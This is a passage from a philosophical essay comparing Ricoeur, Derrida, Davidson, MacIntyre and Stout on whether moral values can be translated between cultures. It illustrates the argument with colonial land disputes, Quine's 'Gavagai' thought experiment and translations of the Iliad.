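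Ricoeur does not support Mei here, because he held that everything can in principle be translated. Foran reports that he thought undeciphered scripts such as Linear A, from ancient Crete, only lacked a translator. Mei would do better to say that moral words often have no *short* equivalents. That is enough to explain what went wrong with "owner" in Lagos, where lawyers needed one word and got a misleading one, but it does not support the larger claim that whole orders of value are incommensurable.

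Even if people can learn a rival order of values, they may not have time. A court has to rule, and a company with a permit may start digging on Monday. Mei's two examples of the immersion required are the historian Philip Mirowski's study of the metaphors that economists took from physics and MacIntyre's comparison of English translations of Homer. Both men were scholars working on texts, and no one was waiting for them to make a decision.

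Mei concedes that the route is laborious and that many disputes do not need it, but considers the quick alternative more dangerous because people come away believing that they have understood. The warning is fair, but delay also does harm. If the two sides spend five years learning each other's histories while the mine stays open, there may be nothing left to protect by the time the clans understand the company. Ricoeur's remarks on retranslation suggest a better answer. Readers use the translation they have, knowing that a better one may come. A court could likewise stop the digging for now, rule on the best account it has, and let the parties return if that account turns out to be wrong, though this works only where the damage can be undone.

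No one can force people to be hospitable, as Mei grants. A company that profits from calling Ruth's field "property with sentimental value" has a reason to keep doing so. Ricoeur thinks the law can make people attend a debate but cannot make them take each other seriously, and he speaks of an "act of confidence" in their capacity to do so. Sen also has to rely on goodwill. Mei cites the philosopher Samuel Freeman, who says Sen implicitly assumes a society of "sincere and conscientious deliberators".

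Sen's procedure may work a little better than Ricoeur's approach when one side acts in bad faith. A judge can order a reluctant government to give its reasons, and other people can then examine them whether or not the government listens. But a judge can also enforce some of what Ricoeur wants by paying for interpreters, hearing elders on their own land, and allowing witnesses to correct the official summary of their testimony. These measures make it harder to misquote the elders and other witnesses, though they don't make the other side welcome them.

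The last difficulty is that Sen already distinguishes comprehension from acceptability. If people have to understand a claim before they can assess it, Sen seems to have already accepted Mei's main point. Mei knows that Sen requires reasons to be communicable, but objects that he takes this to be fairly easy. The objection is justified, because Sen says almost nothing about how strangers would learn each other's conventions. This is a gap in his theory rather than a mistake, and Ricoeur's account of translation could help fill it without displacing the rest.

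In one way, Ricoeur asks for more than Sen's comprehension. In a passage that Mei quotes, he says that consensus requires "admitting a possible truth" in proposals that seem foreign at first. Mei adds that translation requires enough charity to treat the other person as rational and coherent. The company's agent should certainly consider that Ruth may be right, but it is much less clear that a slave has to admit a possible truth in his owner's convictions. He may need to understand them very well, if only to predict what his owner will do. But he can do that without admitting that they might be true, so Sen's distinction is worth keeping in a case like this.

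### Derrida's guest and host

Jacques Derrida, a French philosopher from a Jewish family in Algeria, took a darker view of hospitality. Marcelo (2019), in *Hospitalidade Ética, Hospitalidade Linguística*, explains that for Derrida true hospitality has no conditions. The host takes the stranger in without asking for a name, expecting anything in return, or requiring the stranger to speak the host's language. Real laws of hospitality always fall short of this ideal because they set conditions, such as who may enter a country and for how long, but the ideal needs these laws to have any effect. Derrida also stressed that the Latin word *hostis* meant a guest and later an enemy, and he coined "hostipitality" for this mixture of hospitality and hostility.

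Marcelo adds, following the Irish philosopher Richard Kearney, that a host is someone with the power to decide whom to let in. The British arrived in Lagos and at Gove as strangers, but by the time of the lawsuits their judges were the hosts, and people whose families had been there for generations had to put their claims in English legal terms.

Foran thinks Ricoeur overlooks this kind of power. She draws on Derrida's reading of *The Merchant of Venice*, in which the moneylender Shylock has a contract entitling him to a pound of a Christian merchant's flesh. The court presses him to take money instead, then tells him that he must be merciful, and finally makes him convert to Christianity. For Derrida these are all forced translations, of flesh into money and of a Jew into a Christian. The state invites Shylock to forgive and ruins him when he will not. Foran observes that Ricoeur's essay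 on Europe recommends forgiveness without asking who is in a position to grant it. She adds that he never says outright that translation can oppress people, although colonial governments have often used it that way.

Foran also worries that Ricoeur's host benefits too much from his hospitality. He brings the stranger's words into his own language and enriches it, as the German Romantic translators hoped to do. A host who expects to understand his guest may eventually decide that he has, and stop listening. Foran would therefore keep Ricoeur's practice but add Derrida's claim that something in every other person remains untranslatable. The host would then keep trying to understand his guest without ever feeling comfortable about it.

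Derrida accused Ricoeur of hoping that all meanings would one day come together in a single one. Putt (2015), in *Traduire C'est Trahir*, convincingly defends Ricoeur against this. Ricoeur denies that there is any third text and expects every translation to call for another, so he isn't waiting for a final meaning. Putt points to the two men's readings of the Tower of Babel, the biblical story in which God confuses human language. Derrida continues to treat it as a punishment, while Ricoeur doesn't. Lindemann Lino, in *The Post-Babel Condition*, notes that Ricoeur appeals to the preceding chapter of Genesis, which lists Noah's descendants by their languages before anyone starts on the tower. For Ricoeur, having many languages is simply how human beings live.

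Foran acknowledges that Ricoeur himself warns against complacency, since he thinks translation is never finished, so it is not obvious how much the untranslatable remainder adds. Nobody could check whether it exists, and a lazy judge might even use it as an excuse not to work hard at a translation that is bound to fail. Her point about power is more useful because it directs attention to who chooses the words and who is allowed to reject them. Ruth needs to be able to read the draft agreement, find "sentimental value" in it, and have it struck out, whether or not the mediator believes that part of her will always be beyond him.

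## Davidson: interpreting anyone already requires shared values

Philosophers use the word "charity" for at least three things, one of which is what Mei asks of translators. All of them could matter when Ruth tells the company's agent that you don't sell your dead.

To understand Ruth at all, the agent has to assume that she is talking about graves and a sale, and that she believes her relatives lie in that field. The American philosopher W. V. Quine, and later Davidson, thought that nobody can interpret anyone without such assumptions. The agent might also follow the advice of textbooks on reasoning and look for the best argument behind her remark instead of answering the clumsiest version of it. And he might think well of her, assuming that she means what she says and is not just holding out for more money.

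The agent could argue unfairly and think the worst of Ruth and still understand every word she said, but he could not understand her without making the assumptions that Quine and Davidson had in mind. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) warns against confusing these assumptions with the moral advice to view other people's opinions with "imaginative sympathy". People can choose whether to follow that advice only after they have largely made sense of what the others believe and want.

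### Working out a language from nothing

Davidson's claim rests on a thought experiment he adapted from Quine and called radical interpretation, in which an interpreter must work out what someone means and believes from behaviour and circumstances alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* retells Quine's example of a linguist who hears a stranger say "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past.

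If the linguist, Nora, knew that the stranger, Tam, believed he was looking at a rabbit, she could guess that "Gavagai" meant something like "There's a rabbit". If she knew what the word meant, she could tell what he believed. But she knows neither. Perhaps the word means "There's a fox" and Tam has mistaken the rabbit for one. His behaviour so far fits that just as well.

Nora can often tell whether Tam holds a sentence true before she knows what it means. Suppose she has learned his signs for yes and no. She asks him "Gavagai?" at various times, and he says yes when a rabbit is in view and no otherwise. She then tries another of his sentences, "Melu?", and he says yes only when it is raining.

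To get from these answers to meanings, Nora assumes that Tam is usually right about what is plainly in front of him, which is the principle of correspondence. If it holds, Tam isn't regularly mistaking rabbits for foxes, so "Gavagai" must be about rabbits. She writes down that "Gavagai" is true when a speaker says it at a given time if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker at that time.

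She then hears Tam join the two sentences with the word "ka", and tries the combination in different conditions:

| What they can both see | "Gavagai?" | "Melu?" | "Gavagai ka melu?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rabbit in the rain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rabbit on a dry day | Yes | No | No |
| Rain and no rabbit | No | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No | No |

Tam accepts the joined sentence only when he accepts both parts, so Nora takes "ka" to mean "and". If she took it to mean "or", on a dry day Tam would be agreeing that there is a rabbit while denying that there is a rabbit or it is raining. Anyone might make that mistake once, but Tam would be making it every time. Under the principle of coherence, Nora should assume that he is broadly logical. She has to judge this by her own standards of logic, since she has no others. Davidson's principle of charity combines the principles of correspondence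 and coherence.

Once Nora knows enough of the language, she can also tell when a speaker is mistaken. If Tam says "Gavagai" at dusk while looking at a brown stone, she can attribute the mistake to the poor light and keep her translation. Davidson accepts that in harder cases an interpreter may have to choose whether to attribute an unusual meaning, a muddle or a mistake of fact to the speaker, and that there may not be one correct choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two equally good interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. "Trustee" and "owner who cannot sell" could likewise be equally good translations of the Lagos chief's role.

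### Why two people could not differ about everything

In his 1974 essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", Davidson attacked the common idea that different cultures have different conceptual schemes, meaning that they divide up the world in ways nobody can compare. He reasoned that people with different schemes would be unable to translate some or all of each other's language, and he argued that neither partial nor total failure could show that their schemes differed.

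If Nora could translate nothing that Tam said, she would have no evidence that he was saying anything, because she could not connect the noises he made with rabbits, rain or anything he might believe. Davidson concludes that if we could not even in principle understand a creature in terms of our own beliefs and values, it would have nothing that we mean by "thoughts", rather than thoughts very different from ours.

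Suppose instead that Nora can translate most of what Tam says, and that he tells her an angry ancestor has given his son a fever. She can take this as a belief about fever only if Tam also believes many ordinary things about fever, such as that it makes people hot and weak. If he believed none of them, she would have no reason to think he was talking about fever. So whenever she finds a strange belief, she also finds many familiar ones related to it. In a 1977 passage quoted in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge* (2025), Davidson says he can interpret someone's words correctly "only by interpreting so as to put us largely in agreement".

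If a sentence still puzzles Nora, she can attribute it to an unusual belief or an unusual use of a word. Davidson thinks no evidence could force her to say Tam has a different scheme. He also thinks that if it makes no sense to say schemes differ, it makes no sense to say they match, so he does not conclude that everyone has the same one.

This is another problem for Mei's claim that one order of values is largely untranslatable into another. MacIntyre's answer is that someone who has learned two languages from within can tell what cannot be said in one of them.

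Davidson's argument about complete failure of translation is less convincing, because he infers limits on what anyone could think from limits on what we could understand. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that people who never developed mentally beyond the age of nine could use the same reasoning to deny that anybody has more advanced thoughts than theirs. They would be wrong, and we might be wrong about some other creature too. But this matters little to disputes over land, where both sides are human and share many needs and surroundings.

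### From shared beliefs to shared values

So far Nora and Tam share beliefs about rabbits, rain and fever. In his 1984 lecture "Expressing Evaluations", Davidson argued that interpretation requires shared values too. He used "evaluation" for any attitude from wanting or cherishing something to considering it obligatory.

Davidson begins with how choices depend on both desires and beliefs. Suppose a climber wants to see into the next valley. She may or may not get the view from an easy mountain, but she will certainly get it from a hard one. The easy climb is worth 1 to her with the view and 0 without it, and the hard climb is worth ½. If she thinks the chance of a view from the easy mountain is *p*, the easy climb is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. She will therefore choose the easy mountain if she thinks the chance is better than even, and the hard one if she thinks it is worse. Anyone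 who knows what she wants can learn something about what she believes from which mountain she chooses.

Nora can't begin there, because she doesn't yet know what Tam thinks he is choosing between. Davidson has her begin with a simpler fact, that Tam would rather have one of his sentences be true than another. She can discover this before she knows what either sentence means. Davidson uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory to outline how she could work out Tam's meanings, beliefs and desires together from enough of these preferences. He means the outline to show how the three depend on one another, not how anyone actually learns a language.

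Nora also needs charity to work out what Tam wants. Tam runs indoors when it hails, and he gives his daughter the best of the meat. Nora takes him to dislike being hurt and to want his daughter to eat well, because hail and hungry children affect her in much the same way. She could suppose instead that he enjoys hail and wants his daughter to starve, but she would then have to explain away nearly everything he does. Davidson says she must match his values to hers "in enough to give point to our differences", though not in all matters. He allows that preferences can differ more than beliefs can before becoming unintelligible.

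Davidson concludes that people cannot understand each other without already sharing common ground. They suppose that understanding comes first because they usually know some of each other's language before they start to talk.

Davidson takes the argument further in "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), where he calls a judgement objective if its truth does not depend on who makes it or on their society. He thinks people learn moral words much as they learn the word "rabbit", by hearing "How brave" or "That was wrong" on particular occasions. If Nora had translated one of Tam's words as "brave", and Tam kept using it for men who ran away and left their friends, Nora would conclude that her translation was wrong. So two people who really disagree about whether an act was brave must already share much of their idea of bravery. Davidson thinks these shared criteria settle which of them is right.

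Davidson therefore expects people who know all the relevant facts and fully understand one another to agree on their basic values. If they still differed, and neither ignorance nor confusion explained it, he would suspect that one had misinterpreted the other. He adds that agreement does not make a value correct, and that sound principles can conflict, as when a parent can save only one of two children.

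Davidson ends with an example from Patagonia. Darwin thought the people there were brutes who spoke in grunts, but in the 1880s the missionary Thomas Bridges found that their language had a complex construction and an unsuspected vocabulary. Davidson quotes the travel writer Bruce Chatwin, who observed that people who found few words for moral ideas in "primitive" languages assumed the speakers had no such ideas. Chatwin thought these people had looked for the wrong thing, since even "good" means nothing unless it is "rooted to things".

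*Finding Value in Davidson* (2004) points out that Davidson's case for objective values closely follows his case against doubting the external world. In both, an interpreter has to assume that the other person mostly gets things right. But if Nora and Tam look at a rabbit in good light and only one of them believes it is there, one of them is mistaken, whereas if they smell roast rabbit and only one of them wants to eat it, perhaps neither is. *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons* concludes that Davidson's argument falls short of genuine moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks.

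### How much agreement the argument guarantees

In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer accepts Davidson's account of interpretation for the sake of argument and asks how much agreement follows from it. He takes "basic" values to be the ones an interpreter most needs in order to see someone as acting for reasons at all. If Davidson means only that people who understand each other share some of these values, the claim is plausible but modest. Communists, libertarians and the Taliban all believe in justice, but Lillehammer remarks that this shared belief is little comfort unless there is some way to settle what justice requires.

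Davidson seems to want more than this when he says that shared criteria settle who is right. Lillehammer gives three reasons why they may not:

- **The criteria may themselves need a value judgement.** Two friends may agree that it is right to pay a man a compliment if it will do him good, and know everything about him, but disagree about what counts as good for him.
- **New cases come up.** People may have to apply a moral word to a situation that nobody had in mind when they learned it, and there may be several reasonable ways to do so.
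- **People dispute the criteria.** Competent speakers of the same language disagree about what makes a tax or a law just.

Sen's quarrel over the flute illustrates the last of these, since all three children could appeal to fairness without getting any facts wrong. It doesn't help to say that they have three different concepts of fairness and so aren't really disagreeing. As Lillehammer argues about a similar case, people still have to decide which concept to act on, and the children have only one flute.

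Interpretation still requires agreement on a core of values, the clearest of which are rather formal, such as being consistent and taking the means to one's ends. Lillehammer doesn't deny that people must share some more substantial values too. Nora couldn't make sense of Tam if he differed from her about hail, food, children and everything else at once. But they don't have to share any particular one of these values, because she could make sense of almost any single odd desire if the rest of his life were familiar enough.

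Davidson's own remarks support this limit. In an essay on comparing how much different people want something, he writes that fairness, justice and social welfare "play no favored role" when we work out what other people value. Nora needs to know that Tam wants his daughter to eat, but she can learn this without knowing whether he thinks the harvest was fairly divided.

So Davidson's argument gives good reason to think that a judge in London could find out what people near Lagos meant by calling the chief the owner, because they all knew what it was to plant a crop, keep a promise and turn a stranger away. The argument gives much less reason to expect them to agree on how much the government should pay, or why. They might agree on that too, but they would have to talk to find out.

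### Whether charity remakes other people in our image

Nora fits Tam's words to her own beliefs and logic, and to many of her values. Davidson denies that this distorts Tam's thoughts by turning him into a copy of her. He thinks we have no other idea of what those thoughts are "really" like to compare with her interpretation. In an interview with the philosopher Ernie Lepore, Davidson called "charity" a misnomer, because the principle is the condition for understanding people at all and has nothing to do with kindness.

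The American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who drew on the later Wittgenstein, suggests a reason why interpreters have to assume shared values. A child who has learned to say "feed the cat" soon understands "feed the lion" and even "feed the meter", although nobody has given her a rule that covers all three. She can do this because she sees the same similarities that other people see. Cavell thought that people can talk to each other only because they share such responses, including what they find funny, outrageous or forgivable. If he is right, someone who assumed no shared responses would be unable to understand a speaker's next sentence.

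Cavell's point also suggests that people have more in common in some areas than in others. Almost everyone can tell when a lion has been fed, but what strikes people as an insult to the dead varies much more. Thick words such as "rude" and "chaste" depend on responses of this more variable kind. An interpreter may therefore learn a stranger's words for animals in a month and still misuse her word for disrespect after several years.

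Davidson's reply also doesn't help someone who has been misread. Speed, the Chief Justice in Lagos, fitted the chief into a category that English lawyers already knew. Davidson could rightly say that this was a bad interpretation and that more evidence about Lagos would have corrected it, but Speed had the power to give judgment based on the interpretation he had.

In 1973 another American philosopher, Richard Grandy, proposed a "principle of humanity" to deal with part of the problem. He thought an interpreter should ask what she would believe and want in the speaker's circumstances, rather than try to make as many of the speaker's beliefs as possible come out true. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man in view with a martini glass is drinking water and isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking a real martini in the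 garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wanted Paul's remark to come out true would take it to be about the man in the garden, but it makes far more sense to suppose that Paul meant the man in front of him and made an understandable mistake.

Grandy's principle is useful for moral convictions too. An atheist reading the True Levellers might decide that they can't seriously have meant that God made the earth a common treasury, and must have been making a point about wages. That reading brings their views closer to what she thinks is true, but it loses what they said. If she instead asks what she would have believed as a hungry labourer in 1649 who had grown up with the Bible, she can accept that they meant what they said about God.

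Davidson's later view is close to Grandy's. Davidson says that the easiest errors to allow for in other people are the ones we might have made in their place, and he is willing to find them wrong when their circumstances explain why. Grandy's warning applies better to a cruder rule of maximizing everyone's agreement with the interpreter. But Grandy's principle still requires the interpreter to imagine herself in another life, and she will do this badly if she knows little about that life. To picture that labourer accurately, she needs the kind of history that Ricoeur wanted people to exchange.

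### Gellner's bobility

The British philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner thought charity could also make a society look more reasonable than it is. In "Concepts and Society" (1962), he invented a people who use the word "boble" both for anyone who is brave or generous and for anyone who holds a certain rank or office, without distinguishing the two uses.

A charitable anthropologist might conclude that "boble" has two meanings, as "bank" does in English, which would make everything these people say consistent. Gellner points out that this misses how the word benefits the people at the top. If a mean and cowardly man inherits the office, his neighbours call him boble and give him some of the respect they owe to brave and generous people. Because nobody separates the two uses, he gets credit for virtues he doesn't have to practise.

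Gellner made up the example, but the English word "noble" has worked in much the same way, describing both rank and character. An anthropologist who translated it as two separate words would have trouble explaining why so many families wanted the title.

This does not refute Davidson, who needs people to be coherent on the whole but can allow some confusion. The neighbours reason well enough about crops and weather, and their confusion over "boble" is easy to understand, since they grew up with the word and some of them benefit from it. Gellner does show that an interpreter shouldn't explain away every contradiction she meets. She should also ask who benefits from a contradiction, although the anthropologist Talal Asad has questioned the authority this gives outsiders.

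### Charity in an argument

When two people argue, they usually share a language already, so charity concerns how they treat each other's reasons. *Charity for Moral Reasons?* (Stevens 2021) distinguishes this kind of charity sharply from Davidson's principle. Nora can assume that Tam is right about the rabbit, but if Ruth and the company's agent are arguing about whether anyone may sell a burial ground, neither can assume that the other is right. The agent can only assume that Ruth has reasons that make sense from her point of view, and that her point of view has some merit.

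Stevens argues that he has a moral duty to do so, though other duties may outweigh it. By starting an argument with Ruth, he at least pretends to treat her as an equal whose reasons count. If he makes no effort to find out what they are, he deceives and humiliates her and denies her any real chance to make them heard. The philosopher Ralph Johnson doubted that anyone owes much effort to a sloppy argument, but Stevens replies that many people argue badly through no fault of their own.

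Other writers think that charity often does harm. Stevens, in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, takes up the philosopher Trudy Govier's worry that a charitable listener may improve an argument until the person who made it no longer recognises it. Ruth's mediator did this when he suggested that the field had great sentimental value, replacing her reason with one he found respectable. It would also have been awkward for her to complain, since he was trying to help.

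Lockard, whose work Stevens discusses, finds the same thing happening in politics. Members of a majority turn a minority's argument into something more familiar and then congratulate themselves on having listened. The milder version is easier to accept, so it may replace the original. Lockard also objects to people who demand charity to avoid criticism. A critic who is told "You're not being charitable" has to either repair the argument she was attacking or look mean, and nobody has to answer her objection. Lockard finds that minority critics of mainstream views hear this demand much more often than the people they criticise.

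Stevens accepts both these objections and the case for charity, and tries to reconcile the two by distinguishing kinds of charity. The mediator's kind is "egocentric", because he looks for a reading that is strong from his own point of view. With "emic" charity, a term borrowed from anthropology, he would learn how Ruth sees the world and work out why her reason seems strong to her. That would be a great improvement, but Stevens thinks it is not enough. The mediator could explain very well what the graves mean to Ruth's family without considering whether they give *him* a reason to leave the field alone. Stevens therefore recommends "complex" charity, in which the mediator first understands Ruth's reason as she does and then looks for a way it could matter to him too.

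Complex charity combines the understanding Mei asks for with the testing of reasons Sen asks for. It doesn't guarantee a shared reason, because the mediator may understand Ruth perfectly and still think she is wrong. But if they do share one, it is more likely to be a reason she actually holds.

Charity as a virtue goes beyond fair argument to cover what people think of each other's motives. In *Interpretation under Oppression*, Flowerree traces the moral case for it to Thomas Aquinas, who held that we should think well of people unless we have clear evidence against them. Aquinas admitted that this would lead us into error, but he thought it worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go.

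Flowerree argues that charity of this kind is not enough where one group has power over another, because it can lead to injustice towards third parties and even towards the person we are trying to read kindly. Suppose a colonial official records a family's land as smaller than it is two years in a row. A judge who attributes this to carelessness both times is charitable to the official, but the family loses more land. Or suppose an elder shouts at the judge, and he kindly assumes that she is confused about the procedure. He doesn't charge her with contempt, but he also fails to hear her complaint.

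## MacIntyre: a rival tradition must be learned from within

Davidson's interpreter starts from her own language and translates a stranger's words into it. MacIntyre thinks some words can't be translated this way, and that she can find out which ones only by learning the stranger's language as the stranger did. He had some experience of two cultures himself, having grown up in and around London and learned Scots Gaelic from an aunt, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. He later contrasted a Gaelic culture "of farmers and fishermen, poets and storytellers" with a modern world that had theories instead of stories.

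### One town with two names

In his 1985 lecture "Relativism, Power and Philosophy", MacIntyre imagined someone in Ireland in 1700 who belongs to two communities at once. Suppose her name is Nuala. She speaks Irish with her family and English with the planters, who settled on land the English took from the Irish. Her family calls the nearest town Doire Colmcille, which means St Columba's oak grove. The planters call it Londonderry.

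*More about MacIntyre* (Corfield, 2006) describes what MacIntyre thought people presuppose when they call the same place "Doire Colmcille" or "Londonderry". Irish speakers who say "Doire Colmcille" mean a place that has kept its identity since it became St Colmcille's grove in 546. Planters who say "Londonderry" mean "a settlement made only in the seventeenth century", and presuppose that the settlers had a right to make it and to name it in English.

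The two communities also have different ideas about land. Nuala's relatives and the planters might agree that a certain pasture had never belonged to anybody. The planters conclude that the first person to enclose it could become its owner. Her relatives think it belonged to nobody because nobody could ever own it, so enclosing it was theft. A translator could put "It belonged to nobody" into Irish correctly, and both sides would accept the sentence.

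Suppose a planter writes "I have taken a farm near Londonderry", and Nuala reads the letter to her grandmother in Irish. If she says "near Doire Colmcille", her grandmother will know where the farm is, but the planter will seem to accept a history that he rejects. If she keeps "Londonderry", her grandmother may wonder whose side she is on. Nuala could explain this, but then she would be describing the planter's sentence instead of translating it. The name is untranslatable in MacIntyre's sense because, although her grandmother can learn what it refers to and what the planters mean by it, her community has no expression that its members could sincerely use to say the same thing.

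Part of this dispute is about facts. The Dublin Review of Books' *Stroke City* acknowledges an earlier monastic settlement, but describes it as smaller than the walled city and quite separate from it. London's livery companies paid for the walled city, built between 1613 and 1619. If this account is right, the claim that the place had a continuous identity is weaker than Nuala's family supposes. Historians can investigate that claim in either language.

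MacIntyre's example also leaves it unclear whether the presuppositions belong to the language or to its speakers. The True Levellers had argued in English, fifty years earlier, that the earth was a common treasury, so speaking English did not commit anyone to enclosing pasture. But MacIntyre's claim is about how a community uses its language. *Alasdair MacIntyre On Relativism And The Immigrant* (Chopra, 2016) quotes a passage in which he says that people may use a language so that anyone who joins in presupposes one relationship to land "rather than another". This claim is easier to defend, but it weakens the barrier, because members of a community can argue about how to use their words.

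Nuala may have to choose which community to live in. Since the planters' standards and her family's standards each support their own side, she may decide that each side is right only by its own standards. MacIntyre considers relativism an understandable response to her situation, though he wants to show that she can do better. Chopra, a bilingual immigrant himself, finds relativism attractive for this reason, and admits that his attraction to it doesn't rest only on the arguments.

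A modern reader may feel better placed than Nuala, since present-day English can describe both positions. MacIntyre thinks it is easy to put almost anything into a modern language because its speakers share few assumptions and no canon of authoritative texts. For the same reason, he thinks, they have little to appeal to when they disagree. Corfield, who writes on the philosophy of mathematics, compares modern languages to set theory. Mathematicians can use it to restate both Euclid's geometry and the methods of the Chinese classic *Nine Chapters*. They can then check whether a proof is correct, but they can't use set theory to judge whether the result was worth proving.

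### A second first language

*MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry* (Cooper, 2015) explains that MacIntyre contrasts phrasebook knowledge of a language with having a "second first language". A traveller with a phrasebook can get from the station to his hotel by matching foreign sentences with his own, but he won't follow many jokes, because a joke may depend on any part of the lives of the people who tell it. To acquire a second first language, an adult has to become a child again, as an anthropologist does when she goes to live among the people she studies. Children learning their first language have no sentences to match, so they pick up words along with what people do.

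For MacIntyre, someone has learned a language in this way if she knows how "to go on and go further". She can move from one use of an expression to a notably different one, and perhaps invent a third that other speakers will accept. Cavell's child, who went from feeding the cat to feeding the meter, could already do this. A learner could memorize a phrasebook listing every use of "feed" so far and still not know which new uses people would understand.

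Because Nuala is fluent in both languages, she notices when a sentence in one has no counterpart in the other. MacIntyre adds that each language has its own standards of good translation, so a translation that satisfies speakers of one may not satisfy speakers of the other. An English lawyer might be content to call a Lagos chief a "trustee". An elder who knew English well might object that an English trustee can be a hired stranger, whereas the chief is the head of the family. The lawyer has no reason to suspect a problem, because "trustee" is adequate for all his purposes.

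Cooper sees no sharp line between the two kinds of knowledge. Most people start with something like a phrasebook and improve. He describes his own Spanish as limited and his Ancient Greek as even less certain. This makes MacIntyre's advice more practical, since nobody can now grow up in Homer's Greece.

### Achilles and his translators

In the first book of the *Iliad*, the Greek commander Agamemnon threatens to take a captive woman from Achilles, and Achilles wonders whether to kill him. The scene has many English translations. The Hudson Review's *Achilles Hath the Mighty Hector Slain* (2024) lists George Chapman's (collected in 1616), Alexander Pope's (1715–20) and Robert Fitzgerald's (1974), among others.

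In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre compares English translations of a passage about Achilles in the *Iliad*. Chapman says that Achilles' "discursive part", the part of him that reasons, was drawn two ways. Pope has him "Now fired by wrath, and now by reason cooled". In Fitzgerald's version, passion runs this way and that in his chest. MacIntyre argues that each translator gave Achilles a psychology that readers of the translator's own time would recognise.

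Nothing in Homer's lines corresponds to "reason", which Pope's readers were used to thinking of as the opponent of passion. Homer says Achilles' heart pondered two courses, one of which was to check his *thumos*, the spirit that rises in people when they are angry or eager. Achilles spares Agamemnon because the goddess Athena seizes him by the hair and tells him to stop.

The difference affects how a reader judges Achilles. Pope's reader might admire him for controlling himself, while someone who knew Homer's Greek might admire him for obeying a goddess. Pope's line makes such good sense in English that his reader has no reason to look for a mistake. But even a reader without Greek who compared the three translations would see that each describes a different struggle.

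### Whether one can show that a word is untranslatable

MacIntyre used English to explain what was wrong with these translations, which is awkward given his belief in untranslatability. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, had already noticed others doing the same. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, argued that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", but he used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant. Showing that a sentence is untranslatable seems to require translating it first. Cooper reports that the philosopher John Haldane (not the judge in the Lagos case) thought Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes also applied to MacIntyre's rival languages.

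One answer is that explaining a word differs from translating it. A historian can explain *thumos* in a page of English without finding a word that Pope could have used in his line.

MacIntyre himself replies that untranslatability need not last. On Cooper's reading, a term is untranslatable at a certain stage in a language's history, and a gifted person who knows both languages can make it translatable by inventing new ways to speak. MacIntyre thinks Thomas Aquinas did this in the thirteenth century for the philosophies of Aristotle and Augustine. So a scholar may be able to describe a foreign idea in clear English because somebody has already extended English to express it. Davidson's objection shows that a language can be extended in this way, but it doesn't show that the extension was unnecessary.

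This reply works, but it leaves MacIntyre with a more modest claim. Davidson himself accepts that translation can fail locally, as long as most of it succeeds. Cooper concludes that the most interesting differences between MacIntyre and Davidson have almost nothing to do with this objection.

In *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*, Quirk complains that Davidson treats understanding mainly as matching beliefs, using whatever the interpreter's language already contains. He draws on the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that people's beliefs make sense only against a background of habits and skills, which outsiders pick up by spending a long time with them. Nuala learned what common pasture meant from driving cattle there with her cousins and seeing what happened to people who brought too many, not from hearing a definition.

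### Stout's enriched language

Jeffrey Stout, an American scholar of religion, thinks MacIntyre is too pessimistic about what argument can achieve. In *Ethics after Babel* (1988) he accepts Davidson's view that people who can understand each other already agree on much. If one side lacks a moral term that the other uses, it can add the term to its own vocabulary. Stout calls this "hermeneutic enrichment" and also moral "bricolage", the French word for making something useful from whatever is to hand.

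Suppose Nuala teaches a planter to call the pasture "unownable", meaning that nobody can ever acquire it. He can now state her family's complaint in English and see why the first person to fence the pasture had no better claim to it than the last. MacIntyre could hardly deny that this is a gain, since he praises Aquinas for doing something similar on a much larger scale.

But the planter may reply that no land is unownable. He then understands Nuala's family but disagrees with them. Quirk argues that a larger vocabulary will settle such a dispute only if both sides want to settle it by argument and share fairly specific principles. "Slavery is wrong" is too general to help people who disagree about whether something counts as slavery. Similarly, "Don't take what belongs to others" wouldn't settle Nuala's case, but "Nobody may fence a pasture that others graze" would if the planter accepted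 it. Quirk doubts that modern liberal societies produce many principles this specific, but he calls his evidence for this anecdotal.

In *Ethics after Babel*, a review of Stout's book in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Alan Donagan makes a similar point using the example of abortion. Stout had compared that dispute to one among cosmologists about the origin of the universe. Donagan answers that the cosmologists need more observations, while both sides in the abortion debate think they already have the principles they need. These principles conflict, so they cannot all support one answer. Donagan is right that more words will not end this dispute. Stout's claim that argument might still end it one day is harder to refute, but it doesn't much help anyone who has to vote on a law.

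### When a tradition fails by its own standards

MacIntyre thinks people can sometimes tell which of two traditions is better without a neutral standpoint. He defines a tradition as an argument that people carry on over generations, in which they keep redefining what they fundamentally agree on. Mitchell, in *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry*, describes the stages a tradition goes through. At first nobody questions its accepted beliefs, texts and authorities. Then people notice that these are inadequate and revise them. If the revisions stop working and people can no longer settle their main disputes by methods they trust, the tradition is in what MacIntyre calls an epistemological crisis.

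In an imaginary valley, no family may sell or lease its fields. The elders defend the rule by saying that it keeps every family fed. For generations it does, because young couples clear new fields in the forest. Then the forest runs out and young couples go hungry. Some elders blame laziness and others blame the weather, and they have no way to decide who is right.

The people across the river, who allow leases, say the valley's rule fed everyone only while there was spare land to clear. Now old couples have more fields than they can work, and the rule stops them from letting the young use any. The elders can check this by counting fields. They can also see that it explains why the rule worked for their grandparents.

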